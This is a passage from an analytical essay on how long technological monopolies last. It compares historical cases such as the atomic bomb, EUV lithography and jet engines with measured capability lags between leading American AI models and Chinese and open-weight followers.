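One platform would still make faster progress than several rivals in every case after a loss of 16 per cent, the fall in patenting that Lampe and Moser found, but in none after a loss of 70 per cent, as at the uncompetitive end of Aghion and colleagues' curve. The larger figure is probably too pessimistic, because patents are only a rough guide to the speed of AI research and a platform with a serious rival would feel more pressure than a monopolist without one.

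Even if a less efficient platform stayed ahead, it would have less time for safety work. With β at 0.5 and no copying, an efficient platform would gain 4.5 months on the united rival each year. If it were 16 per cent slower, it would gain 3.1 months a year and would need almost two years to build a lead long enough for a six-month pause.

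## How long have earlier technological monopolies lasted?

The estimates above of how quickly the platform would pull ahead assume that nobody copies it. That assumption rests on Premise 4, that a closed platform can keep its results from outsiders. For centuries, governments and companies have tried to keep technologies to themselves. Some lost their monopoly within a year or two, and others have kept theirs for decades.

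### How quickly secrets spread

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published a study of how quickly the secrets of 100 American firms reached their rivals. Rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. Details of how it worked generally leaked within about a year. If a product takes three years to develop, rivals will usually hear about it before development is half finished.

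Outsiders who learn how an advance works still need time and money to copy it. In a 1981 study of 48 new products, Mansfield and two colleagues found that copying a product took about 70 per cent as long as inventing it and cost about 65 per cent as much. Suppose the platform spends 12 months on an advance, the details leak a year after it finishes, and an outsider then needs 70 per cent of the original time. The outsider will have the advance about 20 months after the platform. The lag could be longer, because rivals could buy the products Mansfield studied and take them apart, whereas a platform could keep its best systems to itself.

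Technologies usually take much longer to spread between countries. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They inferred when each country adopted a technology from how its use grew there afterwards, since use is still growing quickly in late adopters when it has levelled off in early ones. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. A later World Intellectual Property Organization paper, *How do new technologies diffuse*, covers 31 technologies and puts the average at 41 years.

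Technologies have been taking less time to spread between countries. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that countries' levels of use converged three times as fast for technologies dating from after 1925 as for earlier ones.

These averages are a poor guide to how long a monopoly lasts, because they include many countries that were too poor to use the technology or did not want to challenge the leader. A monopoly ends when the first serious rival catches up. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has more relevant figures for six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop. The table also includes the third country to get each one, using Bostrom's dates.

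| Technology | First | Second | Gap | Third, and years after the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union | 49 months | Britain, 7 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union | 36 months | Britain, 5 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States | 4 months | France, 8 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States | 1 month | China, 42 |
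| Intercontinental missile in service | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union | 4 months | Britain, 9 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union | 60 months | Britain, 9 |

The median gap between the first and second country to develop a technology is 20 months, but no gap was close to that. Three were under five months and three were at least three years. In the three short cases, both countries had been working on the technology for years, so those gaps don't show how long it takes to copy a technology.

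The third country typically took eight or nine years. Which column applies depends on which countries join the platform. If the platform were American and faced China, China would be a rival more like the Soviet Union. If China joined too, the strongest outsiders would be countries like Britain and France, which had fewer resources and could often rely on an ally, as Britain did when it bought its long-range missiles from the United States.

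### Britain's spinning machines

In 1769 the English businessman Richard Arkwright patented the water frame, a water-powered machine that spun strong cotton thread. It was already illegal to recruit British artisans to work abroad. Under a law of 1718, artisans who ignored an order to come home could lose their property in Britain. Parliament banned exports of cotton machinery in 1774 and later extended the ban to models and plans.

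Americans tried to get the machines anyway. In 1787 the Philadelphia merchant Tench Coxe paid for a set of models in England, but British officials seized them. The Rhode Island merchant Moses Brown bought some American-made imitations but couldn't get them to work properly.

Samuel Slater spent more than six years learning cotton spinning in a Derbyshire mill that belonged to one of Arkwright's former partners. In 1789 he sailed to New York, hiding his occupation and carrying no drawings. By the end of 1790 he had rebuilt Brown's machines and was spinning cotton with water power, 21 years after Arkwright's patent.

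Brown had the machines but couldn't use them until Slater joined him. Much of what Slater knew was tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and can't fully write down. Such knowledge is hard to steal from documents, but experienced workers take it with them when they leave.

British textile technology spread elsewhere too. Johann Gottfried Brügelmann had opened a water-powered cotton mill near Düsseldorf by 1784 with English help, and the Lancashire mechanic William Cockerill was building wool-spinning machines in what is now Belgium by 1799. Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, toured British mills between 1810 and 1812, memorised what he could about power looms, and had one working in Massachusetts by 1814.

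Parliament let artisans emigrate freely from 1824 and ended the last restrictions on exporting machinery in 1843. British machine makers had lobbied for this because they could make money by selling to the foreign mills that British spinners feared. A platform might have similar trouble with members who would profit from selling to outsiders.

But Britain kept its lead after losing the secret. In 1913, more than a century after Slater's voyage, it still had almost 40 per cent of the world's cotton spindles. Lancashire had experienced workers, specialised merchants and the best machine makers close together, and an emigrant could not take all of that with him. Most of the world was also slow to use the leaked technology. The average country adopted mechanical spindles 130 years after their invention, according to Marginal Revolution's *If technology has arrived everywhere, why has income diverged?*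 (2018), discussing research by Comin and Martí Mestieri.

### The American atomic monopoly

American officials disagreed widely about how long the United States would be the only country with an atomic bomb. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime science, warned that another country with good scientists could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years. He believed the United States and Britain had secured most of the world's good uranium ore, and that Soviet factories could not work precisely enough. In 1948 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

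The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. A CIA memorandum written three weeks later still gave 1953 as the likeliest date.

The scientists were right, and General Groves and the intelligence agency were wrong. The platform's managers could easily repeat Groves's mistake. He knew exactly how hard the work had been for his own side, and he assumed that uranium would stay scarce. But the Soviet Union took over 100 tonnes of uranium compounds from defeated Germany, then found more ore in its own territory and in Eastern Europe.

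Spies also helped the Soviet Union build its bomb. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on Britain's team at Los Alamos, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy of it. Historians usually estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years, so without it the monopoly might have lasted five or six years instead of four. Soviet physicists also had their own design, which was lighter and nearly twice as powerful, but they used the American one first because they knew it worked. They tested their own in 1951.

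The biggest secret was that a bomb was possible, and the United States revealed that by destroying Hiroshima on August 6, 1945. Two weeks later Stalin, who had been funding a small programme, set up a committee with first claim on Soviet resources. The American government also published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project that showed which methods of making bomb material had succeeded.

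The British were secretly recording a group of captured German physicists in a country house near Cambridge when the physicists heard the news of Hiroshima. Werner Heisenberg, who had led much of Germany's wartime nuclear research, at first refused to believe it, partly because he thought a bomb would need tonnes of uranium. About a week later, knowing only that a bomb could be built and without having been given the design, he gave the others a lecture that explained fairly accurately how it must work.

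This kind of leak is hard for a platform to prevent. If it sold access to a system that could do something new, or even announced the results, outsiders would know that the goal was achievable and worth paying for. Keeping that secret would mean giving up most of the money and public benefit the system could provide.

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons was short, but few other countries have built a bomb since. Secrecy is not the main reason. In 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and they had a credible design in under three years.

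Getting the plutonium or enriched uranium is much harder. It takes large, expensive plants that inspectors and satellites can often detect and other countries can bomb, as Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. The treaty and military alliances described earlier also made many governments less interested in trying. Control over the material, together with these political arrangements, has lasted far longer than control over the knowledge.

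### ASML and extreme ultraviolet light

ASML's monopoly has been much more durable. To print the finest circuits, its machines fire a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. The tin turns into a hot plasma that gives off extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Very smooth mirrors then direct the light to a patterned mask and on to the silicon, inside a vacuum because air would absorb the light.

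Japanese and American researchers made the first EUV images in the 1980s. In 1997 Intel and other chipmakers began paying American government laboratories to turn the idea into a manufacturing method. ASML joined this work, but American officials kept out its Japanese competitors, Nikon and Canon, which later gave up on EUV. ASML shipped its first machine for customers to experiment with in 2010, and chipmakers were using EUV in mass production by 2019.

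In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought ASML shares and helped pay for its research. This small pooled effort, which had something like a contribution reward, led to one of the strongest monopolies in any industry. ASML is still the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, sixteen years after the first one.

Supplier networks are a large part of the explanation. ASML doesn't know how to make everything in its own machine. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, another German company, Trumpf, makes the lasers, and thousands of others make parts. Each has its own tacit knowledge, so a spy who copied every file at ASML would still lack much of what it takes to build the machine.

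China has been trying to build its own EUV machine. ASML has never sold it one, and since 2018 the United States has pressed the Netherlands to block such sales, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype in Shenzhen. The government wants it to make working chips by 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China's Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*. The mirrors are one of the main difficulties. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that the prototype had still not made any chips in August 2026.

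In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex unveiled a 15-watt EUV light source and said 90 per cent of it came from Chinese suppliers. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, put mass production three to five years away. Chipmakers have generally wanted at least 250 watts, about 17 times as much. ASML's sources produced roughly 15 watts around 2011 and reached 250 in 2017.

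A light source is also only one part of an EUV machine. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can develop a commercially viable EUV machine within the next decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that China publicises its prototypes partly to persuade other countries that export restrictions are pointless.

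Mansfield's figures lead to a similar estimate. Developing EUV into a manufacturing method took about 22 years, from 1997 to 2019. If copying it takes 70 per cent as long, a country that started in earnest in 2018 would finish around 2033. This is a very rough guess, since Mansfield studied ordinary products, but it falls between the Chinese target and the sceptics' forecast.

China's record with the previous generation of chipmaking machines suggests a long delay before it can match the current one. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reports that China began mass-producing its own immersion deep-ultraviolet machines in July 2026. ASML had been selling that kind of machine for about 20 years. James compares China's five lithography machines a year with ASML's 130.

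A rival can sometimes manage without a technology it can't copy. Chinese chipmakers already make some fairly advanced chips by passing the silicon through older machines several times. This costs more and wastes more chips, but it means a monopoly on the best chipmaking machines is not a complete monopoly on advanced chips.

### Stealth fighters and jet engines

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) compares two cases a century apart and argues that advanced weapons have become harder to copy.

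Britain commissioned the battleship Dreadnought in 1906, and its speed and heavy guns made every other battleship obsolete. The German navy had only slightly more than a decade of experience building warships and had ignored early reports of the new design. Even so, it matched the Dreadnought in three to five years, largely because Germany's steel, chemical and engineering companies already had most of the necessary skills. When the two fleets met at Jutland in 1916, 2.45 per cent of British shots hit their target, compared with 2.3 per cent of German ones.

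China had far more help with stealth fighters, which are hard to detect by radar. A Soviet physicist had published the basic theory in 1962, as The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) describes. China examined an American stealth aircraft that came down in Serbia in 1999, and its hackers took some 50 terabytes of data, including designs for other American stealth aircraft. China began developing its J-20 fighter in the late 1990s and commissioned it in 2017. Despite this help, the J-20 was still inferior in 2019 to the American F-22, which had been in service since 2005.

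Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference to complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. An error as small as three screws that aren't quite tight can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. The knowledge is also spread across large teams. Slater could memorize a whole spinning mill, but more than 6,000 engineers worked on the American F-35, so a defector could bring only a small part of what they knew.

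Even the original maker can lose this kind of knowledge. In the 1990s the United States tried to make more Fogbank, a material in its nuclear warheads, and found that it had kept few records and that almost all the experts had left. Recovering the process took ten years and over $90 million.

Sometimes a rival knows how a technology is made but lacks the machines to make it. Soviet spies found out how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union illegally bought better machines from Japanese and Norwegian companies.

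Two cases can't establish a trend, and the comparison is a little unfair to China, which started further behind in aircraft than Germany had in ships. Gilli and Gilli also ask whether China could equal the American aircraft, but a slightly worse fighter in large numbers might be enough for China's purposes.

Jet engines may be the longest-lasting example. *Why Jet Engines Aren't "Made In China"* (Japi, 2026) says that China has been trying and failing to match Western engines for about fifty years. According to Gilli and Gilli, China spent some $22 billion on a fighter engine between 2010 and 2015. At one point its engines reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 hours of flight, compared with 400 hours for the Russian aircraft China was copying.

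That lead has lasted fifty years, a very long time for a monopoly, but it may now be ending. Liang (2026) reports in *China's new-generation high-thrust Tianshan turbofan engine reaches internationally advanced standards* that a new Chinese engine is already flying in advanced fighters. The performance claim comes from the manufacturer through a state newspaper, so it is weak evidence that China has caught up. The report is better evidence that China has stopped depending on older engines.

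### When experience becomes a handicap

So far the followers have mostly tried to match what the leader already had. Outpacing the platform would mean passing it, and economists have a theory of when followers pass leaders.

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued in the 1950s and 1960s that countries which industrialise late have some advantages. They can borrow technology that others paid to develop, install the newest equipment, and use large banks or the state to raise money quickly. Germany did much of this in the late nineteenth century. During that period, according to American Affairs, other powers caught up with Britain's industry even though Britain had the largest empire in history.

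This explains how a latecomer catches up, but not why the leader doesn't adopt the new technology first. Elise Brezis, Paul Krugman and Daniel Tsiddon offered an answer in *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (1993). In their model, workers become more productive as their country gains experience with a technology. Suppose a worker in the leading country makes 10 shirts a day with the old method, and a worker in the lagging country makes 4. With a new method, a worker makes 6 a day at first and 20 after years of practice.

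Switching would lower the leader's output per worker from 10 shirts to 6 but raise the follower's from 4 to 6. So the follower switches, gains experience, and ends up making twice as many shirts per worker as the old leader. The leader's companies have good reason not to switch, because experience spreads through the whole country's industry, and a company that took the early losses would be paying to train its competitors.

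Overtaking is likely in this model when four conditions hold:

- the new method looks worse at first to those who are good at the old one
- experience with the old method is of little use with the new one
- the new method eventually becomes much better
- wages are much lower in the following country

By 1913, 87 per cent of American cotton spindles were rings, a newer type that needed less skill to operate. In Britain the figure was 19 per cent, because Lancashire had plenty of workers who were highly skilled with the older machines. Japan combined ring spinning with low wages, and in 1933, more than 140 years after Slater's voyage, it became the first country to overtake Britain as the largest exporter of cotton cloth.

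The Soviet Union's nuclear warheads were heavier than American ones, but this handicap helped it in space. It built a bigger rocket to carry them, and that rocket was powerful enough to launch the first satellite. ASML was also once a latecomer to lithography machines, a market that Nikon and Canon led in the 1990s.

The obvious danger to a platform is that a new design replaces the transformer. The platform's staff, software and perhaps chips would be suited to the transformer, and the new design might look worse in early tests. The platform would also give up revenue by moving chips from serving customers to an unproven design, while an outsider with few customers would give up less.

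But unlike the leader in Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon's model, the platform would be a single organisation that keeps the benefits of its own experience, so it would have a reason to accept early losses. It could also easily afford to assign 5 per cent of its researchers to unpopular ideas, though its managers might not listen to them. Clarence "Kelly" Johnson, one of the greatest aircraft designers of the twentieth century, believed that Lockheed's first stealth aircraft would never fly. Lockheed built it anyway, which suggests that an experienced leader can escape the trap if its experts can't veto everything.

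### Where AI software and AI chips fall

Leaders have kept technologies longest when a rival needed many separate skills, suppliers and machines as well as the idea.

| Technology | Time until a rival had it | What the rival needed besides the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought | 3 to 5 years | Steel, engineering and shipbuilding industries |
| Atomic bomb | 4 years | Uranium, reactors and the backing of a large state |
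| Water-powered cotton spinning (US) | 21 years | One experienced worker and local craftsmen |
| F-22 stealth fighter | 12 years for an inferior version | Thousands of specialists, advanced engines and software |
| EUV machine | 16 years so far | Thousands of specialised suppliers |
| Modern jet engines | About 50 years | Special materials, precise manufacturing and long testing |

Spinning machines took longer to copy than this pattern would predict, probably because people and news travelled slowly and few Americans were trying until the 1780s. How long a monopoly lasts depends on how hard rivals try as well as how difficult the technology is to copy. The Soviet Union got the atomic bomb four years after the United States because it was willing to sacrifice almost anything for it.

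A monopoly on AI algorithms would fall near the short end of the range. Many algorithms are ideas that a researcher can remember and explain in an afternoon, and that others can discover independently. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages, is a good comparison. British government cryptographers discovered its two most important methods in 1973 and 1974 and kept them secret. Academics who knew nothing about this work had discovered both by 1977, so better security would not have preserved the monopoly.

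Model weights are even easier to copy if an outsider can get access to them, and unlike stolen plans for a fighter jet, they are useful without a factory. Gilli and Gilli expect weapons to become harder to imitate as their software grows more complex. That may be true of weapons that contain AI, but a thief can run a model without understanding it.

The skill of training models is somewhat harder to transfer. Researchers learn by experience which data to use, how to tell early that an expensive run is failing, and what to change when it does. Nobody can read most of this knowledge from a model's weights. But people take it with them when they move, as Slater did, and a few dozen of the right people might be enough to transfer it.

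AI chips are at the other end of the table. Making the best ones requires ASML's machines and TSMC's factories, where a chip goes through hundreds of delicate steps that engineers have spent years adjusting. A newcomer could not do the same even with complete instructions. China's progress with lithography suggests that a determined state needs at least a decade, and probably longer, to recreate this supply chain. However, a monopoly on making chips does not stop outsiders from using them, because they can still smuggle or rent them.

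History therefore supports premise 4 much better for hardware than for software. If the platform's lead depended on secret algorithms, the closest precedents suggest it would last a few years at most. If outsiders also lacked chips, they could learn everything the platform knew and still be unable to train as large a model, much as a physicist with a good bomb design can do little without plutonium.

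That protection would come from a few companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan, Germany, Japan and the United States, and from governments that stopped them from selling to the platform's rivals, rather than from keeping the platform closed.

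## How quickly do rivals catch up in AI now?

Rivals now usually match a leading AI model's test results within three to ten months, although the figure depends heavily on the tests and on what counts as a match. This is much shorter than the lead of a few years that history suggests secret algorithms could provide.

### Measuring the lag

Most estimates of the overall lag use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI models' results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. It uses all the results together to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, with mathematics similar to a method for comparing students who sat different exams. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150, and Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

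Epoch AI measures a lag by taking the best follower on each day of a period, working out how long ago the frontier was at that level, and averaging the results.

The US and UK governments run their own tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, in five fields, including mathematics and cybersecurity. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only cybersecurity, as does one of the studies in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

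| Follower | Tested on | Period | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Overall index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models | Overall index | January to May 2026 | 4 on average | Epoch AI |
| Chinese models | Overall index | 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | April 2026 | 8 | CAISI |
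| GLM-5.2 | Several fields | June 2026 | 6 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |

Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so these rows mostly cover the same models. The Chinese average is longer partly because some of the best open-weight models in 2023 and early 2024 were American. No Chinese model beat GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after its release.

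The four-month figure is also generous to open-weight models. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as level with a closed one unless the closed one is significantly better, so it can match the closed model with a slightly lower score. If the open-weight model has to score higher, the lag rises to six months.

AISI gives a range because the lag depended on the task. On 70 short exercises, GLM-5.2 did as well as models four months older. In a simulated attack on a company's network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. For most of 2025, AISI measured a lag of six to ten months.

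A lag of a few months can mean a large gap in ability. On CAISI's scale, the best American model it tested alongside DeepSeek V4 had more than ten times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task.

Ordinary people need models small enough to run at home, which take longer to arrive. In August 2025 Epoch AI reported that models that fit on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier's performance within a year. Its list of work on open models, which runs to late October 2026, has no newer estimate, but its index allows a rough check. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, released in April 2026, has 35 billion parameters, few enough to fit on an expensive gaming card if each is stored in half a byte. It scored 145.0 on the index, a level the frontier passed in April 2025. So the lag for home users still seems to be about a year.

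### Tests that flatter the followers

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 was about two months behind the American leaders. CAISI, which chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, found V4 eight months behind. The models were almost level on published mathematics contests, where DeepSeek scored 96 or 97 per cent. But on a secret set of tasks that involved rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek scored 44 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78.

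Developers can train on the questions in a public benchmark, deliberately or by accident, or keep adjusting a model until it does well on them. Both are harder when the questions are kept private. *How far behind are open models?* compares nine public benchmarks with eight private ones. For each benchmark, it measures how long open models take to reach a given score after a closed model first does. The lag was four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten on the private ones. The lag was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and has grown since.

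Private tests have problems too, and these can make the followers look worse than they are. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes set the models up badly, and OpenAI had access to most of the questions in one private mathematics benchmark. CAISI avoided the first problem by running DeepSeek V4 on its own rented hardware and still found a lag of eight months, so I trust the longer estimates more for general ability.

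Results also vary widely between tasks. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten the newest ones from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* describes a report in which Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that China had caught up.

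A week after the launch, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a large gap in a different skill. The testers gave Kimi K3 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser and asked it to turn them into working attacks. It never ran code of its choice, the most serious kind of attack. The leading models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

Such a gap can shrink quickly. Z.ai's score on the same benchmark rose from 24 per cent with GLM-5.2 to 54 per cent with its next model, GLM-5.3, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The best American models scored 77 or 78 per cent. But on *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work by Surge AI, which sells training data, GLM-5.3 passed 0.4 per cent of attempts and Kimi K3 passed none, while the best American model passed 10.8 per cent.

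Even two broad indexes can give different estimates of the gap. The index from Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, gives a lot of weight to everyday office and coding tasks. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) calculated that Kimi K3 was less than two months behind the frontier on that index. On Epoch AI's index, it was four to five months behind.

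The trend is unclear for the same reason. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap between US and Chinese models at about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. Two months later, Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reported that no Chinese model was in Artificial Analysis's top ten. The best Chinese model scored 47 and the leader 65, a gap of 18 points, up from 4 in January.

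Artificial Analysis had meanwhile made its index harder and given private questions 60 per cent of the weight, which explains some of the change. But Huxiu also reports that the best American score rose 7 points in little more than a month, while the best Chinese score rose 1. In July, scaling01 had projected from trends on this index that Chinese models would pass American ones in late 2027. The autumn's results went against that projection, which is a good reason not to extend the new trend very far either.

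### Old leads and current ones

All these lags measure how long followers took to match the leader's past achievements, so they can't show how long a follower will take to reach the leader's current position. If the platform made a breakthrough today that would take everyone else two years to match, its measured lead would be the same tomorrow as it was yesterday, because the followers would still be matching its older achievements.

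scaling01 tried to estimate the forward-looking lag as well. Anthropic announced a model called Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected users. If the two fastest-improving Chinese developers stayed on their trends, they would match its estimated score in late December, between eight and nine months after the announcement. That is well over Kimi K3's backward-looking lag of about five months.

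Leaders also have models that outsiders haven't seen. Anthropic's staff were using a version of Mythos Preview by February 24, six weeks before the announcement. The public got a model with a similar score, Claude Fable 5, in June. Measuring Anthropic's lead from June would understate it by more than three months.

Followers can hold models back too, as Z.ai did when it delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking skills. The important factor is how much longer the leaders wait than the followers. A closed platform could wait as long as it liked, which would make it very hard for outsiders to tell how far behind they were.

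### Competing with a tenth of the compute

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu, two of the main Chinese developers, combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how developers with so much less compute stay close to the leaders.

Companies with less compute might catch up by having better ideas. The shortage pushes them to try risky methods that might save a lot of compute, and DeepSeek has invented several good ones. But richer companies can run more experiments and so test more ideas, and some inventions, including the transformer, help more in larger training runs. Richer companies can also pay more. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI therefore expects the companies with the most compute to innovate faster, if anything.

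Followers can also copy. They read papers, hire people from the leading companies, and work backwards from what a new product can do. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. OpenAI previewed o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, and DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, four months later. Epoch AI's rough estimates suggest that R1 needed about a tenth as much training compute as o1.

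Copying still takes time and money. A company that learned a rival's whole method on launch day might need three months to train its own model. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend more on experiments than on their final training runs, so they can't copy everything. Ideas and staff also move to the leaders, who can study every open model in detail.

The most useful shortcut is probably distillation, in which a follower asks a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 reached some mathematics scores with a tiny fraction of the compute that ordinary training would have needed, though the savings were smaller on science questions. Epoch AI thinks distillation might make a follower's compute several times as effective across a broad range of skills, but says the evidence is patchy.

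Distillation has limits. The smallest distilled version of R1 scored 29 per cent on a mathematics contest where the original scored 80. Distilled models also tend to know fewer facts and still need a lot of trial-and-error training to reason well in new situations.

People disagree about how much Chinese companies rely on distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a similar accusation against Moonshot, and The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's uneven cyber results support his claim. Those results are weak evidence, because a model trained to do well on popular benchmarks would be uneven too. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that the Chinese companies' pace is "really not a distillation story".

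Cheaper computing, the last source of help for rivals, also helps the leaders. By December 2026, the leaders' models were sometimes cheaper as well as better. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's index at $1.01 a task, while GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08.

A rough calculation shows how far these advantages could shorten a follower's lag. The compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute can match the runs they did 17 months ago. If copying and distillation make its compute four times as effective, the lag falls to about 7 months. Multipliers between three and five give lags of 9 to 5 months, roughly in line with the test results. The agreement could be a coincidence, since the calculation ignores any secret algorithms the leaders have and any good ideas the follower comes up with.

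### What a closed platform could shut off

| Source of help | Value to a follower | Could the platform shut it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own inventions | Probably no greater than the leader's | No |
| Published research | Saves months on each idea | Yes, for members' research |
| Products it can study | Shows what is possible | Only by not releasing them |
| Hired staff | Large for some skills, but people move both ways | Partly, through pay and secrecy |
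| Distillation | Several times more from the same compute | Mostly, by not selling the best models |
| Cheaper computing | The same for everyone | Only by restricting chips |
| Stolen weights | Could close the whole gap at once | Partly, through security |

If the platform shut off all copying and distillation, a rival with a tenth of its compute would be 17 months behind instead of 7, according to the rough calculation above. The United States is already trying a milder version of this. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months as chip controls tighten and American companies crack down on distillation.

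If a platform sold access to its best models, rivals could still train their own models on the outputs, a method called distillation. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, or word fragments, from its exchanges with Claude. At $4.50 per million tokens, the price of one of OpenAI's smaller models in spring 2026, that many would cost $450,000. Even at ten times that price, they would cost $4.5 million, less than 0.5% of the cost of a $1 billion training run.

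The platform could look for customers who asked suspiciously many questions, but a determined rival could spread its questions over thousands of accounts. Keeping the best models for internal use would work better. Today a company that does this may lose customers to a competitor, and a distiller can switch to the competitor's model, but a single platform wouldn't have those problems. It would still give up a lot of revenue, though, and members who had joined for access to the best AI would want to use it.

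Theft could undo all of this. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each its weights would take up 2.8 terabytes, far less than the roughly 50 terabytes taken by the hackers who stole American stealth aircraft designs. If members held copies of the weights, a thief wouldn't have to break into the platform's main site. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA models, and within about two weeks somebody had posted them publicly online.

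American officials have accused Chinese AI companies of stealing intellectual property, and DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) describes the Trump administration's threats to retaliate. However, the measured lags suggest that Chinese companies are not routinely releasing copies of stolen frontier models, because the copies would score as well as the originals. The lags can't rule out theft, since a government that had stolen a model might keep it secret.

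A rival that stole the platform's model weights would catch up only to the model as it stood on the day of the theft. To get ahead, the rival would still need the staff and compute to build the next one. It could use the stolen model to help with the research, so theft would matter more as AI systems got better at AI research.

### Following without overtaking

Epoch AI reports that every model that topped its index between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American. It counts London-based Google DeepMind as part of an American company. Its newer table, which runs into August 2026, also shows only American models in the lead. In July, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 157.3, behind the leader, Claude Fable 5, at 162.5. In December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all top ten places on Artificial Analysis's index. Chinese models have taken first place on particular tests, such as website design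 and one cybersecurity benchmark, but not overall.

American companies overtake each other often. GPT-4 led for about a year from March 2023, and Epoch AI finds that the next-longest lead lasted just over three months. Between March 2025 and June 2026, the top score passed from OpenAI to Google and back twice, and then to Anthropic. Some of these leads were smaller than the margin of error.

These three companies had fairly similar amounts of compute at the end of 2025. So well-equipped companies have often overtaken one another, but there is no case on record of a company with a tenth of the compute taking the overall lead. That supports the argument for the platform, which would contain every company that has recently overtaken a rival.

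More compute doesn't guarantee a better model. Epoch AI's speculative estimates imply that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's AI company, used over seven times as much training compute as GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored three points higher. A badly run platform could waste its compute advantage in the same way. Epoch AI also doesn't rule out an algorithmic breakthrough that would let a poorer company take the lead, although two past breakthroughs, the transformer and the first reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI respectively.

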